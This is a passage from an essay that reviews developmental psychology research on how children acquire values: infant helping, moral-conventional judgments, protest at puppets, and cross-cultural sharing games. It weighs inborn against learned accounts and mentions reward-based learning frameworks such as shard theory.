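Helping someone takes more effort than choosing a puppet, so it is better evidence of concern. In an experiment published in 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 toddlers aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they hardly knew. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and could not reach it. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. He looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then looked at the child as well, and finally named the problem aloud. He never asked for help, and the toddlers got no reward or praise.

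Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped the experimenter at least once, mostly in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them. They were much less likely to hand him a peg he had thrown down on purpose, so they were not just playing at fetching things. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also picked up objects he could not reach, though they did not help reliably with harder problems such as the cabinet task. Simple helping evidently doesn't require language or moral instruction.

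The experiment rules out reward from the man as the reason the toddlers helped that day, but not the influence of their previous 18 months at home. Families give babies plenty of encouragement and thanks for their first attempts at helping, so the toddlers who walked over to the cabinet may already have been encouraged or thanked hundreds of times.

In 2017, Audun Dahl and colleagues tested whether encouragement and praise affect how often infants help. They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months a series of simple helping tasks. Adults encouraged half of the infants to help and praised them when they did, and gave the rest neither. Among infants under 15 months, those who received encouragement and praise helped about twice as often, and they continued to help more for several trials after the adults stopped. Encouragement and praise made no difference among the older infants.

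Here, external reward seems to affect helping just as it begins, but not a few months later. The experiments with cubes fit this pattern, since praise made no clear difference to how often 20-month-olds helped. Perhaps praise gets a baby started, and then the baby finds helping rewarding in itself. But Dahl and colleagues both encouraged infants to help and praised them when they did. The praise can reinforce helping, while the encouragement may simply tell a baby what the adult wants. A 13-month-old who does not understand why a woman is stretching out her hand would benefit from a hint, whether or not the praise afterwards felt good. Testing a group that received only praise would help to separate the two effects. The younger infants who received neither also helped sometimes, so encouragement in the laboratory did not start their helping.

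If helping is rewarding in itself, the reward could come from being the one who helps or from seeing the other person's problem solved. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tried to distinguish these possibilities in 2012 by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with excitement or tension. The children's pupils narrowed by about the same amount whether they helped an adult themselves or someone else did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. The children apparently wanted the adult to get help and did not much mind who gave it. For a theory of internal reward, this suggests that relief at the end of another person's trouble is part of the reward function by the age of two, though the experiment cannot show whether that relief is inborn or learned.

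### Crying, comforting and fair shares

Newborns get upset when they hear another newborn cry, more than when they hear a recording of their own crying or other sounds of similar loudness. Some psychologists regard this as a primitive form of empathy. It may only be a reaction to an unpleasant sound, and babies may react less to their own cry because they have heard it most and got used to it. Their crying also doesn't help the other baby. Still, an inborn displeasure at someone else's cry is a useful starting point for an account like Byrnes's, since a child may later discover that comforting people makes the crying stop.

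A study that Geraci and colleagues cite found that three-month-old babies showed concern when someone was in distress, and that those who showed more concern were more helpful later. During the second year, many toddlers begin to pat a crying person or bring a toy. The study is some evidence that early concern and later helping are related, but a parent who comforts a baby warmly also sets a daily example and passes on genes, and both could contribute to the link.

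Researchers have also asked whether babies expect people to share things out equally. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers measure how long they look. In an experiment by Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack (2012), 19-month-olds looked longer when a woman gave both of two toys to one toy giraffe than when she gave one to each of two giraffes. The infants did so only if the giraffes had moved and talked like living things. Researchers later reported similar expectations in four-month-olds.

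A child can expect something without caring about it. Through self-supervised learning, a child who has watched food being handed round a table would come to predict that everyone gets some. This explanation is more plausible for the 19-month-olds than for four-month-olds, who have seen few meals shared out. In 2011, Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville found tentative evidence of something more than prediction. The 15-month-olds who looked longer at an unequal division of food tended to be the ones who gave away their favourite toy when an adult asked for one. Those who gave the toy they liked less, or no toy, did not look longer at the unequal division. It is unclear which causes which, since children who share a lot may come to expect sharing from others.

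### Whether there is a moral core

Hamlin drew the strongest conclusion from the early results. *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) proposes that people are born with a moral core, a basic sense of right and wrong that stays largely intact throughout life and limits what experience can change. This is a form of moral nativism, the view that some moral concepts, preferences or learning biases are inborn. Another form is moral foundations theory, which holds that evolution prepared people for several separate moral concerns.

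In *A sociomoral quarrel*, Ruffman and Kong (2026) reviewed the main kinds of evidence for moral understanding in infants, including studies of empathy, fairness and the choice between helpers and hinderers. They concluded that each kind of finding either does not replicate well or can be explained without moral understanding. They put the first clear evidence at about 18 to 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves and to understand that other people have their own feelings. On their view, a younger child may be upset by the noise of someone's distress but cannot yet be sad for that person.

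Ruffman and Kong are right that no single experiment on infants shows moral understanding. Hamlin's newborn study leaves open whether the babies' interest was moral or only social. But the age they propose for the emergence of moral understanding counts less against nativism in general than against the idea of a core present from the start. People grow second teeth and beards years after birth without learning to. Similarly, a capacity for sympathy that depended on self-awareness could be largely inborn and still not appear until the second year. However, a child of 18 months has had so much experience that its helpfulness could also be largely learned.

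The ManyBabies result is strong evidence against the claim that babies of 5.5 to 10.5 months reliably prefer helpers in the hill show, at least with that film. The hill study had been the best-known evidence for an innate moral core. But the ManyBabies result is weak evidence about whether babies have an inborn reward function, because a baby could be born to enjoy smiles and dislike crying and still not care which of two wooden shapes had pushed a third up a slope. The experiment also could not detect an inborn bias that makes kindness easier to learn than cruelty, because the babies had not yet learned much of either.

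The result also does not show that reinforcement produces concern for others. Shard theory is compatible with either the presence or absence of a clear preference at ten months, because it does not specify the age by which children should come to like helpful strangers. Dahl and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the researchers changed what the adults did and then observed what the babies did next.

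## Interviews and puppet studies on moral rules and conventions

Unlike infants, most three-year-olds can answer simple questions about right and wrong. They also object aloud when someone does something the wrong way. Psychologists have used both abilities to test whether children think hitting is wrong only because adults forbid it. If children got all their values from adults' punishments, every forbidden act should seem wrong in the same way, and a rule should stop mattering once adults drop it.

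### The interview

Piaget and Kohlberg thought young children do see rules like this. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg, doubted it. From the 1970s, he and colleagues including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana asked children about two kinds of breach. A moral breach, as they defined it, harms someone, treats them unjustly or violates their rights. A breach of convention goes against a custom that the group could change, such as what to wear or how to address a teacher.

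Suppose an interviewer tells a four-year-old girl about two boys, one who hits a classmate and one who eats spaghetti with his fingers, and asks her the same four questions about each. The answers here are invented but typical of what researchers have found.

| Question | Hitting a classmate | Eating with the fingers |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was it? | Very bad | A little bad |
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No, it would still be wrong | Yes, then he can |
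| Would it be all right at a school in another country? | No | Yes, if people eat like that there |
| Why is it wrong? | Because it hurts | Because you're supposed to use a fork |

Psychologists call this the moral-conventional task. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a survey by Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Turiel's group classifies the answers by the second and third questions. A child who thinks an act is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, is treating it as a moral breach, while one who thinks permission or local custom would make it acceptable is treating it as a breach of convention.

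In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy. The boy thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it would harm others. But he thought a child could take his clothes off on a warm day if the school had no rule against it.

*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that more than 100 studies have found that preschoolers distinguish breaches of moral rules from breaches of convention. In one of them, *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues (2012) tested 70 American children aged two and a half to four three times in a year. In the first round, the children as a group already made the distinction on every question. Machery and Stich conclude that most children make it by their fourth birthday, and call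 the results an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Kohlberg and Piaget on this point.

Children also distinguish moral rules from conventions when asked about events they have just seen. Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, sent pairs of observers to preschools around Santa Cruz, California. When a child aged three to five broke a rule, one observer described the event on tape and the other asked a child who had watched whether the act would be wrong without a rule against it. A judge who did not know the hypothesis later used the descriptions to classify the events as moral or conventional, and agreed with the children on 43 of 46.

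### Whether punishment could teach the difference

Adults punish both kinds of breach, so a pure reward account has to explain why children judge them differently. Nucci and Turiel rated how intensely the preschool staff reacted and found almost no difference between moral breaches (1.42 on average) and breaches of convention (1.45), which does little to support the explanation that adults get angrier about hitting than about mess. One teacher who caught a boy drawing on things with a crayon called his behaviour ridiculous and told him he would be scrubbing it off after school.

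The staff also reacted less often to moral breaches than to breaches of convention. They responded to 37.5% of the moral breaches, and other children dealt with the rest. These percentages exclude a Montessori school whose teachers did not react to any moral breach. Only an adult responded in 46 of the 50 breaches of convention, and in three of the other four a child repeated what an adult had said earlier. A child at these schools who judged acts by how often adults objected would conclude that jumping rope indoors is worse than hitting.

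This is good evidence that children do not judge a breach only by how much scolding it brings. However, the results are preliminary and come from four schools. They also do not rule out external reward altogether, because adults reacted differently to moral breaches and breaches of convention. In responding to moral breaches, adults gave a reason to do with the victim in 54% of cases and encouraged the victim to tell the other child how it felt in 39%. They met 71% of the breaches of convention with a command or a request. Parents also treat the two kinds of breach differently. Audun Dahl and Joseph Campos reported in 2013 that parents step in physically more often over moral breaches and talk more about harm, and Dahl and others found in 2014 that mothers sound angrier about moral breaches. A child could therefore learn from adults alone that "it hurts" is the reason to give for one kind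 of rule and "we don't do that here" for the other.

Victims also punish moral breaches. When preschoolers responded to one, they did so physically about a third of the time, for example by hitting back. A boy who has been hit back a few times has reason to think that hitting would end badly for him even if the teacher allowed it. His classmates don't hit him for breaking a convention, such as by eating with his fingers.

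Children also responded emotionally in 67% of these cases, with angry commands or tears. If another child's crying is unpleasant to hear, as it seems to be even for newborns, then hitting brings an internal punishment that a teacher cannot remove. Meltem Yucel and colleagues found in 2020, as other researchers have since, that moral breaches cause more physiological arousal in young children than breaches of convention do.

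Simple Q-learning would still not produce the right answers in the interview, because it keeps only one number for each act in a given situation. Suppose a scolding is worth −2 to a girl and a classmate's tears −3. Hitting is then worth −5 and eating with the fingers −2. If the interviewer asks her to imagine that the teacher allows both, she cannot tell from the −5 alone how much to subtract. She has to picture what would happen without the scolding. The classmate would still cry, so hitting would be worth −3 and eating with the fingers 0. Shard theory can accommodate this, since it includes a learned model of the world as well as reinforcement.

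In Turiel's own explanation, children arrive at moral rules by reasoning. A child who sees someone pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt, compares the event with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people ought not to push. Machery and Stich object that this does not explain why she prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, or how she gets from a preference to an "ought". An inborn dislike of others' distress would explain the preference but not the "ought", since a child can dislike the noise of a drill without thinking that drilling is wrong.

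The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed in 2002 that children learn rules from the people around them, and that a rule seems to hold even when someone permits breaking it if breaking it arouses strong feelings. He tested this by asking people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking from it. Participants judged the spitting to be more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas to school, and those who were easily disgusted were less willing to accept it even if the hosts had allowed it.

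When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009, 71% of participants thought Bill's behaviour had a bad effect on someone else, so most did not consider it harmless. The researchers also measured disgust two weeks in advance, so that reading about Bill could not influence the answers. They found no link between disgust and the judgments, which weakens Nichols's case. They suggest that people are born with something like a prohibition on harming others, which gives special force to the rules about harm that they learn. But neither experiment shows where the special concern about harm comes from, because an innate tendency to find others' pain unpleasant would give the same results as an innate prohibition.

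### Psychopathic offenders

If distress at other people's pain teaches children the difference between moral rules and conventions, people who feel little of it should have trouble learning that difference. Psychopaths generally reason normally and know the rules, but show no guilt when they break them. In 1995 James Blair gave the moral-conventional task to 20 offenders held for murder or manslaughter, 10 of them psychopaths. The psychopaths answered alike about both kinds of breach, while the other 10 answered much as ordinary adults do. Blair later reported similar results for children with psychopathic tendencies.

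Sackris counted 1,830 citations of the study, many in works of philosophy that take it to show that psychopaths do not really make moral judgments. The details fit that reading badly. Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere convention, but they treated conventions as if they were moral rules, perhaps because offenders who hope for release have a reason to sound strict about everything.

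In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this problem with a version of the task that forced participants to choose between the two categories. Among the 109 offenders they tested, total psychopathy score did not predict performance. A 2013 review that shared an author with the study concluded that any defects in psychopaths' moral judgment are subtle.

The larger study is more convincing, and it counts against the idea that people need to feel others' distress to tell moral rules from conventions. An adult can learn the difference from a lifetime of hearing what people condemn and why, which requires only self-supervised learning. But someone can know that hitting is wrong even when it is permitted and still not mind it. Psychopaths may have this knowledge but lack the motive to act on it, which would also fit the older finding that they acquire conditioned fear poorly. The interview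 mainly measures knowledge, so it is limited evidence about values.

### Objections to the task

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed that nearly all the harms in these interviews were schoolyard acts, such as pulling hair. Blair had asked even murderers about such acts. Kelly and colleagues wrote stories about more adult kinds of harm and showed them to 1,635 adults online. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had forbidden the act.

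| Act | Said it was OK when forbidden | Said it was OK when not forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Abusing commandos in training | 9% | 58% |

In the first three rows, most people still condemned the act when nobody had forbidden it, as Turiel would predict. In the last three, the share who condemned it differed by about 40 to 50 percentage points depending on authority. Participants also judged a whipping on a ship 300 years ago much more leniently than one in 2004, which means many did not think the rule against it held at all times. The participants were volunteers, and in most of the stories the order of the two versions affected the answers, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain effects this large.

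Defenders of the distinction replied that the stories changed other things besides the rules. In *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, Quintelier and Fessler (2015) recount Fraser's 2012 argument that whipping may once have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober, and so to keep the crew alive. Participants may also trust the army to know whether rough training is necessary. Someone who thinks harm is acceptable only when it prevents something worse could then judge the cases differently without changing principles.

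Quintelier, Fessler and a third researcher had already tried to remove this problem. Their story was set in 2010 on a ship in international waters, flying the flag of a country that allowed both whipping and withholding food. The crew regarded whipping as the normal punishment in one version and going without food in the other. In both, an officer gave a drunken sailor five lashes. More participants accepted the whipping where it was customary, even though the sailor suffered just as much and the ship was no less safe. Custom therefore seems to affect how adults judge this sort of harm.

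Quintelier and Fessler also applied the objection to the standard interviews. If an interviewer asks a girl to imagine a school with no rule against hitting, she may still assume that the teachers dislike it, that parents complain and that the victims have not agreed to it. If she imagines a school with no rule against eating with the fingers, she has no reason to think anyone would object. Her answers would differ even if she thought actions were wrong only because other people disapproved of them. This is a serious problem for using the interviews as evidence against explanations based on external reward, because the girl may just be predicting that hitting would get her into trouble anywhere. To rule this out, an interviewer would have to describe a place where everyone, including the victims, thinks hitting is fine, and it is doubtful whether a four-year-old could imagine that.

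Jonathan Haidt disputed the other half of the distinction, the claim that people treat harmless breaches as conventions. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in the United States and Brazil about disgusting or disrespectful acts, such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it, or someone cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, condemned such acts even if they were customary in another country. Turiel's supporters can object that Haidt did not ask about authority and instead asked whether the person deserved punishment, which people may think is true of anyone who breaks a rule. But Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's, and participants still treated many acts as moral violations even though they had called them harmless.

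Machery and Stich mention a 2002 conference paper in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral violations with breaches of convention that children considered equally serious. The children no longer distinguished the two kinds in their answers about rules or in the reasons they gave. If others can repeat this result, much of the distinction children seem to draw between moral rules and conventions may come from comparing bad acts with trivial ones, a difference that external punishment could explain more easily.

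Machery and Stich think it is an open question whether the task identifies a separate kind of moral judgment. Stich is one of the critics, but the mixed evidence supports their caution. Sackris goes further, arguing that the mind has no distinct process for moral judgment. These doubts weaken the arguments of philosophers such as Susan Dwyer, who inferred from the early and apparently universal distinction that children are born with a moral grammar. The interviews are still good evidence for the more modest claim that four-year-olds see hitting and bad table manners as different sorts of offence.

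### From two and a half to three and a half

Testing the same children at different ages can show more about how the distinction arises. In *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, psychologists at the University of Munich tested 93 children at two and a half and again at three and a half. Puppets hurt someone, destroyed someone's property or sorted objects the wrong way. The researchers recorded whether the children protested and asked them whether the act was all right.

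At two and a half, children who judged the moral breaches harshly also tended to judge the incorrect sorting harshly, with a correlation of 0.78. A year later the correlation was 0.30. Variation in one kind of judgment accounted for about 61% of the variation in the other at first, and 9% later. This suggests that whatever makes one toddler stricter than another applies at first to rules in general. The younger children could still have seen a difference between the two kinds of breach, because the correlation would have been perfect if every child had rated hitting exactly one step worse than incorrect sorting.

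Children who protested a lot at moral breaches at two and a half tended to do so a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), whereas early protest at wrong sorting only weakly predicted later protest at it (0.13). Early judgments about sorting also predicted later judgments about moral breaches (0.48). Children may begin with a general idea of what is not allowed and only later treat harm as special. This is somewhat closer to Kohlberg's view than to Turiel's, which Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024) describe in *Development of Moral Cognition* as the view that moral and conventional knowledge emerge side by side. Alternatively, toddlers who are ahead in language may understand questions about sorting sooner and later understand questions about harm better too.

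One would also expect this sequence if toddlers learn first from an adult's "No!", which sounds much the same for every rule, and then from what happens to the victim. The study did not measure what the parents did, so it cannot show whether this explains the sequence.

### Protest at puppets

Children also defend rules without being asked, as they did when a puppet left out a useless step in Kenward's experiment. Hannes Rakoczy, Marco Schmidt, Michael Tomasello and colleagues developed a simple way to study this. An adult shows a child how to play a game with an object, and a puppet then plays it differently. From about age three, children often correct the puppet, with remarks like "No, it does not go like this!", or put the object where the adult had put it. *The emergence of human prosociality* reviews experiments in which three-year-olds also protested when someone destroyed or threw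 away another person's property.

The child in these experiments is not the victim and gains nothing visible by protesting. Imitation alone does not explain the protest either, since the adult in the game has not scolded anyone.

Three-year-olds can treat something as a rule without being told that it is one. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* describes an experiment in which they saw someone do something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object once, and protested when another individual did something else with it. Nobody had rewarded the first action. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) had 64 three-year-olds and 128 five-year-olds make up their own way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then arrived and used the toy. The researchers found that young children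 enforce even rules like these, which no adult had taught or shown them.

Some researchers take such behaviour as evidence of an inborn psychology of norms. In an influential 2006 model, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with one mechanism that detects their group's rules and another that makes them want to follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them. In this model, people learn the rules themselves from their group.

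Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, thinks that ordinary learning is enough to explain the protests. The explanation has several parts:

1. A child copies an adult's new action because copying has often paid off in similar situations, and because the result is now familiar.
2. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and to find the unexpected unpleasant. When the puppet does something else, the child feels uncomfortable.
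3. The child has learned that saying "Stop!" can make someone stop doing an unpleasant thing, just as pressing a button can start a toy.
4. Adults often smile when a child stands up for a rule, so the child becomes more likely to do it again.

Children confuse what is usual with what is right, which gives this explanation some support. Heyes cites an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and sometimes said things such as "that's not allowed". Children also disapprove of animals that are unusual for their species, although no one expects animals to follow rules.

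Familiarity can also explain why children defend a game they made up a few minutes earlier, but it may not explain how strongly they react after a single demonstration. Three-year-olds often see unfamiliar things without objecting. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, they should be just as unhappy when the wind blows the toy into the wrong place. A study could test this fairly directly by comparing how children react when the wind misplaces the toy and when someone does, as long as the children knew that no one was responsible for the wind.

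Shard theory holds that genes cannot detect a learned concept such as "someone is breaking a rule", so it requires an account like Heyes's. The alternative is Byrnes's inborn drive to follow norms. The behaviour of three-year-olds cannot decide between the two because, as with over-imitation, children that age have had too much practice. Heyes points out that early development is evidence for an inborn mechanism only if the child's surroundings offer too little to learn from, and parents talk to small children about sharing, hitting and proper behaviour all the time. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how much of this talk and reaction each child receives, and see whether children who receive little of it start to protest at a later age.

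## Comparisons of children across societies

Most parents in one town praise and scold their children for roughly the same things, so a study there cannot show how the children would have turned out under different customs. Comparing societies gives some idea of how much children's values can shift on average. Heritability does not measure this, because a trait can be highly heritable within each of two societies even when the difference between them is due entirely to upbringing.

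Adults' average views about everyday behaviour can change quickly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about what behaviour is appropriate in everyday situations. Compared with answers collected twenty years earlier, people had become more permissive overall, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Genes do not change enough in twenty years to explain this shift. However, many everyday norms are conventions, and a child gives up nothing by holding an opinion about them. Researchers who study children have mostly used games in which the child has to give something up to be fair.

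### Refusing an unfair share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat face to face. In each of 16 rounds, an experimenter set out food treats for both of them, and one child chose whether both would get their treats or neither would. In half of the rounds, the experimenter set out one treat for each child. In the other half, some of the deciding children were offered one treat and the other child four, while the rest were offered four and the other child one.

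Blake and colleagues measured how much more often children refused unequal offers of food than equal ones. A child who refused an offer by pulling the red handle lost food and gave nothing to anyone, so refusing was not generous.

In all seven countries, children came to refuse offers that gave them less than the other child. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by about ten in Mexico, where the children came from a Maya village of about 500 people. Children in only three countries, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also refused offers that gave them more than the other child, and they began several years after they had started refusing smaller shares.

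Refusing the smaller share may have little to do with fairness, since a child may just not want a rival to get ahead. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) found that children refused some of these offers even when there was no other child to get the larger share. Children aged eight and nine refused the larger share only when a partner was present, perhaps because they cared about the partner or were afraid of looking greedy. The game is therefore weak evidence that the older children had internalized fairness.

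The result from Uganda is hard to interpret. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have encouraged equal sharing. But *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children’s Cognition?* reports that in another task, American children threw away an item they could not divide equally, while Ugandan children tended to give it to someone. A child who has learned never to waste food has a good reason not to use the red handle, whatever she thinks of inequality.

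Children also object to unfairness between other people. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in six countries. Children in every country intervened against selfish sharing, sometimes giving up something of their own to do so.

### When children begin to follow local adults

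*Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) studied generosity among 326 children aged 3 to 14 from Los Angeles, a Fijian island, and communities of Aka in the Central African Republic, Himba in Namibia, Shuar in Ecuador and Martu in Australia. In one game, a child could take two treats or take one and give the other to a familiar child sitting opposite. In another, the child got one treat either way and decided only whether the other child got one too.

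When children could give without losing anything, they gave more as they got older, in much the same way in all six societies. When giving meant losing a treat, they gave less as they got older, until middle childhood, in every society. After that, children's giving began to differ between societies, and the older children's choices became more like those of local adults. The samples were small. Only 22 Martu children took part, about two for each year of age, and no Martu adults did.

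A larger study also tested whether telling children what is right affects what they do. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) had 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies choose between keeping two rewards and sharing them equally with an absent, anonymous person. Before choosing, everyone watched a short film of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. In the neutral version, the adult said both options were OK. Other children heard the adult say that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. The adult never made a choice, so the children had no action to copy.

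After the neutral film, 54% of adults in Phoenix shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and 20% of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. From about the age of eight, children shared more in societies where more adults shared, and the relationship was statistically clear by about ten. This finding is based on only eight societies, and the figures for adults are rough. The Shuar figure comes from 20 adults, so the true proportion could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

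The other films had a large effect in the six societies where House and colleagues used them. In one of their two best-fitting models, the film in favour of sharing added 1.47 to the log-odds that a child would share, and the film against it subtracted 1.00. If 40% of children shared after the neutral film, about 74% would share after the film in favour of sharing and about 20% after the film against it.

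House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same responsiveness to norms, and that this responsiveness produces the differences between societies. The timing only partly supports this. In four societies, the film in favour of sharing began to have a reliable effect at about age six to eight, shortly before children began to resemble local adults. In Berlin and Phoenix, it had an effect by age four, years before children began to resemble local adults. The estimated increase in its effect with age was also borderline, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.81. A model with a common path of development fitted better than one with a separate path for each society, but with only 58 Shuar children divided among three films, moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

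The children may also have been obeying. They had to tell the experimenter which option the film had called right, and a child who has just said that keeping both is wrong may be embarrassed to keep both. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix had learned to do whatever adults call right.

As they get older, children also come to resemble local adults in ways other than how they share treats. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) tested fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13. They also asked other children and adults in each community what people should do. Children's behaviour and their own ideas of what was right tended to move towards the community's norms in middle childhood.

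### What the games can miss

Children can adapt to a place without changing their values. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) had 99 children aged 9 to 11 from the Boston area divide 13 quarters with a child they didn't know from their own neighbourhood. The children then saw a slideshow of an invented neighbourhood where people behaved either well (for instance, cleaning off graffiti) or badly (spraying it), and divided quarters with a child from there.

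Children who had seen the badly behaved neighbourhood gave a median of five quarters, and those who had seen the other neighbourhood gave a median of six. The slides had not shown anyone giving money, and nobody rewarded the children for changing how much they gave. Their opinions about whether acts such as littering were acceptable stayed the same, and as far as the researchers could tell, the slideshow did not affect how much they later helped with a dull task. The medians differed by only one coin, but the result suggests that some of the differences between societies reflect what children expect of the people around them, not what they care about.

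A game can also fail to show a real difference between societies. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) studied two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The BaYaka think that anyone who has food must share it and that others have a right to ask for it. The Bandongo treat food as the family's property, share it mainly with particular relatives and keep track of debts. Yet when adults could keep two sweets or give one away, both peoples gave at estimated rates of between 36% and 45%, whether the recipient was from their own group or the other.

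Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children acquire sharing norms in middle childhood. Their game is poor evidence for this, because they estimated the starting rate in infancy at 42%, which leaves almost no later change whose timing could be estimated. Their estimates of the age at which children reached the adult level also had margins of error of six or seven years either way. They warn that choices in such a game are unlikely to match how people share in real life when they mostly deal with people they know.

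When the researchers asked adults how they had learned to share within their own group, 77% of BaYaka adults described watching or imitating others, while 63% of Bandongo adults described being told. Societies may therefore differ in how children learn values as well as in which values they learn. Similarly, a parent's generous example made children more generous in rural India but not in an American city. But adults' memories are incomplete. No BaYaka adult mentioned being sent to deliver plates of food, although the researchers had seen children do this every evening.

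### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory offers one explanation of why societies have similar moral concerns but weigh them differently. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004. In the version by Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, people are born with a first draft of the moral mind, which culture then edits. "Inborn" here means organised in advance of experience, so an inborn concern can still change a great deal. The theory also holds that quick intuitions usually come before moral reasoning, and that morality has several separate foundations. Originally there were five:

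- **Care** is a dislike of other people's pain.
- **Fairness** is a concern with justice and with returning favours.
- **Loyalty** is a readiness to make sacrifices for one's group.
- **Authority** is respect for leaders and traditions.
- **Purity** is a concern with keeping the body and soul free of contamination.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people are rewarded according to what they contribute. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.

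To count as a foundation, a concern should be common when people judge others' behaviour, produce automatic feelings, be widespread across cultures, show signs of innate preparation and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. If children learned to admire cruelty as easily as kindness, that would be evidence against care as a foundation. Purity could still be a foundation if one society had little concern for it, because foundations need not be universal. Losing one foundation would not refute the theory either, since its supporters expect to revise the list. Blake's results fit the theory, but many other results would too, because the theory does not specify how much culture can change innate tendencies.

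An article in Behavioral Scientist, *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, objects that the theory's list of foundations has no underlying principle that could predict further ones. It also calls purity an anomaly because it does not concern how we treat other people. *Values in Context* (2024) found that the foundations may better predict which side people take on an issue than whether they see it as a moral issue, and suggested that authority may be a matter of convention. If so, respect for authority might belong, in Turiel's terms, with conventions such as table manners rather than with moral rules such as the one against hitting.

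Much of the evidence for the theory comes from a questionnaire for adults. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that studies in several countries found that people's answers fit the five foundations poorly. Some scales were also unreliable, especially outside the West. In a comparison of 27 societies, a short version of the questionnaire lacked measurement invariance, meaning the same score did not reliably indicate the same level of concern in different places. A Brazilian and a Korean who both agreed that disgusting acts are wrong might have had different acts in mind, so researchers could not safely compare national averages.

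Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire using data from 25 populations, and found that it worked better and that the foundations were related differently across cultures. By 2026, researchers had examined the new version in Ghana and Germany. It may well be a better measure of what adults value, but it cannot show that the foundations are inborn, because someone raised in a religious family could have learned several rules about purity together and would answer the questions about them alike.

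### Explaining early similarity and later differences

The similarity among young children across societies is less certain than the differences that appear later. Callaghan and a colleague (2018) conclude in a review that sharing emerges early and at similar levels in very different cultures. But *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes young children as markedly selfish, with a good deal of variation within and between cultures. In the eight-society study, the youngest children in Berlin and La Plata, Argentina, were the least likely to share, although the adults there were the most likely.

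If the early similarity is real, it could come from inborn preferences that culture later changes. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* cites four-month-olds' expectations of equal division as initial support for an inborn concept of justice, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The results on costly sharing are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Children in all six societies became less generous before they began to resemble local adults, so an inborn preference for equal shares would have to weaken in every society, or be outweighed by a growing desire for treats, before local culture strengthened it in some of them.

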